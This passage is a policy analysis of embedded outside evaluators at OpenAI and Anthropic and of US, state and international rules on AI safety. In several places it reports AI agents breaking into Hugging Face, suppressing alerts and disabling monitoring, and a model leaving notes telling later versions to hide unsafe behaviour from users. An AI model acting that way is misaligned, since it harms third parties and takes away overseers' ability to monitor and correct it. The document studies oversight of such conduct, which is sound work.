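Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order changes, while METR can publish its findings but can't make Anthropic act on them.

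Transluce can report publicly only on released models, which is a serious limit because internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public.

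Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought it looked much like contract work, since Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

### The gap between the promise and the terms

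Several safety researchers said OpenAI's November terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Her comments appear in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

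Some of the evidence for this criticism comes from the parties themselves. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to see roughly as much of the company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise and feared the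 company was retreating from it, but he was glad OpenAI had let credible evaluators in at all.

The limits on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

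OpenAI has some reason for these rules, since a casual remark can be mistaken or give away an unrelated secret. But the rules make it hard for a worried employee to speak to Apollo in confidence. METR had asked developers in October to let evaluators hold private interviews.

### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was going back on its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

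The NPR report does not give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, so it can't show whether the three lost their jobs because they supported outside evaluators. OpenAI responded to the broader charge by saying that it expects to deepen its work with assessors. Korbak may have been bitter about losing his job, but his description of the terms agrees with that of Transluce, which had no such grievance.

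If the dismissals did have something to do with evaluators, other employees might become more careful about helping them. That would matter because outsiders with limited access rely on employees to tell them where to look.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public within three weeks of the announcement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of the training of a single model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions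 while the two sides were still talking.

Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how much it was withholding. Both men may be describing the same access, since a company's largest training run is also one part of one model's training. If so, they disagree about whether that access is enough for what Apollo has agreed to find out.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment and control, or that of their successors. The concern has some basis. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo is to assess four claims:

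- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

A single training run could disprove the first claim, because one clear case of rewarded subversion is enough. It can't establish the third, which covers everything OpenAI's staff do with the models. Even good access to records of internal use would leave a lot of room for doubt. If Apollo read n randomly chosen records and found no attempt, the highest rate of attempts that would still be reasonably likely to produce this result is about

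p ≈ 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

With 10,000 clean records, p is 0.0003. If the company had 10 million such records, they could still contain about 3,000 attempts. The formula also requires that Apollo choose the records at random and recognise subversion when it sees it. If OpenAI chooses them, the formula guarantees nothing.

In a memorandum, Nightingale's researchers similarly called the access insufficient and expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is valuable because readers might otherwise take an inconclusive report as reassurance. OpenAI could still remedy much of this by granting more access during the four months.

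### Accenture's commercial ties

On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

The letter's first condition rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, sells AI consulting to companies and governments, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses. If Faculty found that a Claude model was unsafe to deploy, Accenture could lose sales. Faculty's evaluators may be honest, but unlike METR's, they would have a reason to hesitate before reporting such a finding.

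Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group is unlikely to have. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer's fee, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling services built on Claude.

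### METR's findings on Anthropic

METR published its most detailed study of an AI developer on 5 November, after an eleven-week investigation. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. The study was separate from the work of the embedded team that had arrived in October, though it involved a similar kind of access.

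METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as assistants. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure came partly from informal polls, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey.

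In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not have made this kind of judgment about gpt-oss-120b in 2025 because OpenAI did not share the thresholds it was using.

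Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what was causing the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, and the headline finding was unflattering to a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But secrecy also protects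 Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Because they can't see the redacted evidence, they have to trust METR's judgment.

Anthropic probably learned little from the report. About six weeks earlier, in the safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, the company had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and McCandlish wrote that many of the new report's conclusions matched his own. The new report had more effect on outsiders. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

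McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it stood relative to its safety policy, and would take new steps on safety and security. Amodei later published a second essay describing what he wants from AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken in that direction. Neither the promise nor the essay shows that Anthropic changed a plan because of METR.

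### Making developers answer

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The most developed proposal for avoiding this comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

They want evaluators to work continuously inside a developer and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Each report would list the recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The developer would then have three duties:

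- It names a senior employee responsible for safety, who is formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response.
- It publishes a follow-up report that says which recommendations it intends to adopt and how.
- It reports periodically on its progress.

Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as the trust that oversees Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues think that, as the practice matures, evaluators should take the worst of these to a government body if everything else has failed.

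This amounts to a duty to respond, like the one the US Secretary of Transportation owes the National Transportation Safety Board, except that an AI developer's duty would come from its own promise rather than from law. But an evaluator who stayed inside the company could see whether it had made a change, whereas the safety board often has to judge that from what the recipient of a recommendation sends it.

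Naming one official deals with a common failure, in which everyone accepts a recommendation and nobody carries it out. The official would need the kind of standing Schonland had at Montgomery's headquarters, because a safety manager who can't delay a training run would be accountable for other people's decisions.

The November agreements contain little of this. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which also receives Transluce's full findings. But Transluce's published list of terms includes no requirement that OpenAI say publicly what it will do about those findings.

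### How much the incidents changed

The July attack quickly changed OpenAI's behaviour. Within weeks it had let outsiders into its offices to study one of its worst failures, and by November it had agreed to host four organisations. This fits a sense of predicament fairly well. OpenAI had discovered that it could not contain its agents, and it opened its files before it had any findings to accept or reject.

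The incidents explain less of what Anthropic did. A METR employee had worked inside the company in March, and the study of research speed began before Amodei's promise. Anthropic had been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to want independent people to vouch for it.

Political pressure was growing at the same time. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both companies had signed the White House accord, so it is hard to tell how much they wanted help and how much they wanted to satisfy politicians.

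The terms also developed differently at the two companies. OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, when the attack was still recent, and settled on narrower access two months later. Fading interest could explain the change, though broad promises often shrink when lawyers write down the details. Anthropic's terms became more generous over roughly the same period. The incidents may have helped evaluators get into both companies, but how much they could see there depended on what each company was willing to allow.

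The clearest case of a developer acting on an embedded assessment predates the July incidents. METR (2026) reported that after the March pilot, Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses METR had found in the company's monitoring. No comparable fix can yet be traced to the August report on OpenAI or the November report on Anthropic.

The newer agreements had barely begun to produce results by early December 2026. Transluce's six weeks of work were just starting and would run into January, and nobody had set a date for Apollo's final report. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model, so Apollo's and Transluce's reports would come too late to affect that release.

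## What governments did with advice on AI safety, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators access by voluntary agreement, so either company can later restrict it. A government can make outside review compulsory, or at least require developers to publish what they know. California, where both companies are based, has the fullest record of how a government used advice on such rules. Its governor vetoed a safety bill, asked experts what to do instead, and signed a different law a year later. The experts' report and the law are both public, so anyone can compare them.

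### The veto and the working group

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the rejected bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt.

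California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 after heavy lobbying from both sides. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and might overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The same day he named three experts to help the state find a better approach: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill.

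The three led a working group of mostly academics that published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles but did not propose a bill. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify". The group drew on cases such as the tobacco industry, where companies knew far more than the public about the dangers of their products. It wanted AI developers to disclose more, and outsiders to be able to check those disclosures.

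### What SB 53 kept and left out

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. The early 2025 version would have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster, but it did not require developers to publish anything about safety. In July, after the report came out, he added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A change to a bill's text that can be dated to after a report is better evidence of the report's influence than a governor's praise for it.

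The law's wording is even better evidence, because the opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word. One of these named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and sharing information with the public as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature kept that sentence but removed third-party evaluations from it.

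| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers disclose more about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new model | Mostly enacted |
| Developers disclose how they get training data and what effects their models have after release | Neither | Left out, though another state law requires summaries of training data |
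| Outsiders evaluate models, with legal protection for good-faith testing | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Weakened, with no duty to use any and no legal protection |
| The state considers protecting a wide range of whistleblowers, even when the danger they report breaks no law | The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | Narrowed |
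| Developers report harmful incidents to the government | Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days | Enacted, with a narrow definition |
| Officials can update the thresholds that decide who is covered | A state department reviews the definitions every year | Mostly enacted |

Wiener's July version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in September. The bill then passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

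Wiener had wanted a law on AI safety since before the group existed, so its report probably mattered more to Newsom, who could sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without conceding that his veto had been wrong. The parts that lawmakers weakened most would have let outsiders check a developer's claims. A company that already has a safety plan can publish it with little trouble, but an auditor may find that the company isn't following it.

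Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records act. Companies may be more candid in private, but independent researchers can't check the reports for mistakes.

California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law had been in effect for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it did not cover the attack, according to Pho (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Wiener called this a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked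 the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### Making audits compulsory

A California working group recommended third-party evaluation in June 2025, but lawmakers left it out of legislation three months later. In September 2026, after the break-ins, Newsom signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, on the blog AI Central, calls them the first state framework for independent AI auditing. The state's response to advice on auditing can be compared before and after the break-ins, as the response to the Hart–Rudman commission's advice can be before and after September 2001.

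The experts' advice had not changed in the meantime, but others were also asking for the laws. According to the blog, Newsom signed the bills the day after OpenAI dropped its opposition. The July attack may have made him more willing to act, or it may have removed the strongest opponent, because a company whose agents had just attacked another company was in a weak position to argue against audits.

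The two laws may also demand less of developers than their subject suggests. As first proposed, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety, and would have given developers that volunteered some protection in court. Neither original bill required developers to hire an auditor.

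Illinois requires third-party safety auditors under SB 315, a law by state representative Daniel Didech. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to do so. Similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia only told its officials to study whether it was feasible to have private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check developers' safety.

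The Illinois legislature had passed its bill, the strictest of the state laws, by early June 2026, before the July break-ins. This timing is evidence against the idea that governments take safety advice only when they are in trouble. Illinois could build on existing laws in California and New York, so its lawmakers had only one large step to take. They also had less to lose if a developer moved away.

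The blog AI Central argues that OpenAI's agents escaped because of decisions about how to isolate and supervise a test, and that none of the new laws or proposals dealt with those decisions. It also argues that large companies gain from the rules they now support because they can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than small ones. The first criticism is fair if auditors only read safety plans. It is weaker if they examine how a developer secures its tests, as Brundage and colleagues proposed, so its strength depends on what officials require an audit to include.

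Some members of the working group have tried to influence that stage too. Cuéllar, Scott Singer and Ian Klaus helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report from November 2026 on how California should put its law into practice. Like the members of the 9/11 Commission, they kept working on their advice after delivering it.

### Federal advisers after January 2025

By the end of 2024 the U.S. federal government had three main sources of advice on AI safety. Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 law. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department but external to the companies whose models it tested.

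President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government their safety test results. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the AI board. The board's main product had been a voluntary guide to using AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Because the board included executives from the companies that sold the technology, the government lost little independent criticism by dismissing its members.

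Congress had created the National AI Advisory Committee, so the administration could not easily abolish it, but it could leave the committee idle. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the committee had not met in public since Trump took office. Senators from both parties, however, reintroduced a bill that builds on some of the committee's recommendations. The bill would authorise federal scientists to develop voluntary AI standards and set up places to test AI systems. Two of its sponsors, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, had also sponsored the legislation that created the committee, so they may have been receptive to its advice from the start.

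The AI Safety Institute continued its work after Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In its AI plan a month later, the administration told the centre to assess leading models for national security risks. It also told the centre's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

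The testing survived because it suited the new government's interests as well as the old one's. The administration could keep taking advice about hacking and biological weapons as a matter of national defence, but not advice it associated with its political opponents. The companies also wanted the testing to continue because the centre found flaws they could fix.

In June 2026 Trump brought back part of what he had revoked by ordering a voluntary system under which the government could examine leading models before their release. He seemingly did so in reaction to the models' hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Developers could still refuse, so the order gave officials less power than Biden's had. But Trump had shown little interest in such tests and wanted them once the danger looked more immediate, which fits the idea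 of a sense of predicament.

### The White House Accord

The July break-ins strengthened the case for binding rules. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), J. B. Branch argued that developers were still deciding for themselves how to test models, what result was safe enough and what to tell the government. He wanted Congress to set standards for these decisions that a court could enforce.

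The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking or reaching other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
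- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last two layers resemble what outside researchers had been asking for. Brundage and colleagues had proposed in January that auditors report to a company's board, and six large companies accepted the principle within the year. But the accord leaves out what outsiders would need to judge the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditors' findings or responding to them publicly.

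Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should appear around 1 February 2027. It is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, but the officials who lead it work for the president.

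### The case against binding rules

Vance has been the administration's clearest advocate of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a preference he repeated on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In a February 2025 speech in Paris, he argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry and help authoritarian rivals. He also told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect the company more than the public. OpenAI's change of position in 2026 lends some support to that warning, and AI Central, which is on the opposite side politically, reached much the same conclusion.

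Another argument is that nobody yet knows what a good rule would require, so a law written now could lock in bad tests. Even researchers who want audits admit that the most rigorous ones are beyond current methods. The accord allows for waiting, since its signers say it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

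The administration and the industry also object to having different rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is very weak evidence of what safety rules for a handful of developers would cost.

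These arguments are stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty to disclose. The California group shared many of the administration's worries about innovation and weak evidence, so it recommended transparency first. If nobody knows which tests work, publishing results is one way to find out. The voluntary approach also depends on each company continuing to cooperate, and OpenAI had already agreed to narrower access than it had promised.

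The White House opposed even modest disclosure laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A Utah House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In December 2025, Trump had also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

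### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, later proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would impose national safety rules on the developers of the most powerful models and, in exchange, stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

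The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A cabinet secretary could restrict a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

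This would give outside reviewers who found a grave danger and could not persuade the developer some hope that an official with power to intervene would read their findings. Reviewers have lacked that hope since the first company boards. IAPP's *A View From DC* traces the audit requirement in the earlier draft of the legislation to the Illinois bill, so the state's decision to act on the advice helped bring it to Washington.

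Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which left them little reason to accept his terms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. She also wanted more incident reporting, and audits for developers that use AI to build its successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

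Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, and Trahan had not released a full text. If the bill does not pass before the old Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the committee responsible for it (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

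### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Bonta wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from those practices.

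The complaint also shows that an official can demand information that an adviser can't. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with his office and published detailed reports. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

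Bonta based his case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, citing its report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. A prosecutor can reasonably use such evidence, but other developers may conclude that they should write less down or keep evaluators away from embarrassing records, much as the Oppenheimer hearing gave advisers a reason to be guarded. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same things would reduce this problem, because keeping quiet would not protect a company.

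California sued OpenAI, one of its most valuable companies, despite having economic reasons not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI-related venture capital had brought the state $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Economic interest alone therefore does not explain the state's conduct. By early December, the case was too new to have changed anything at OpenAI.

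### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked for a shared account of the science of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, the British government provides the staff, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominate someone to a panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

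The report gives no policy recommendations, because its mandate is to summarise the evidence and leave the choices to governments. China and the United States would be unlikely to support shared recommendations on how to regulate their companies, but they might accept a common description of what AI models can do. Pielke's separation of advising from deciding is stricter here than almost anywhere else. This protects the report's credibility but somewhat reduces its salience, since an official who reads it still has to work out what to do.

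The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it has no adoption rate to measure, and no major government decision is clearly traceable to it. Its influence is more likely to be conceptual. The California working group drew on it to describe the risks of AI, so it may have had a small indirect effect on SB 53. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. He could recommend measures there that he could not recommend in the report, so some of the code may owe more to him than to the report.

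### The European and UN panels

The European Union's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to start an investigation. It provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union or is powerful enough to belong in the Act's strictest category. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

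The Commission must inform a board of the member states' representatives before it acts on an alert. It may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself, and order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to use these powers, decide by a deadline, or publish its reasons if it does nothing. In the US, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any of them.

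The Commission could not begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and no enforcement decision is known to have followed an alert. The alert system may still matter if a developer ignores its own evaluators, because the panel does not need the developer's invitation.

The United Nations acted on one piece of advice unusually directly. In September 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended an international scientific panel on AI as the first of its proposals. Governments endorsed the idea that month, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts. However, the new panel is also advisory, and creating it did not require any government to change how it treated AI companies.

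The UN panel's yearly reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe any. The panel presents them at a meeting of governments, which can discuss them but don't have to respond. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has more authority over the leading AI developers than any other government, voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel can still inform other countries, but no national decision can yet be traced to its work.
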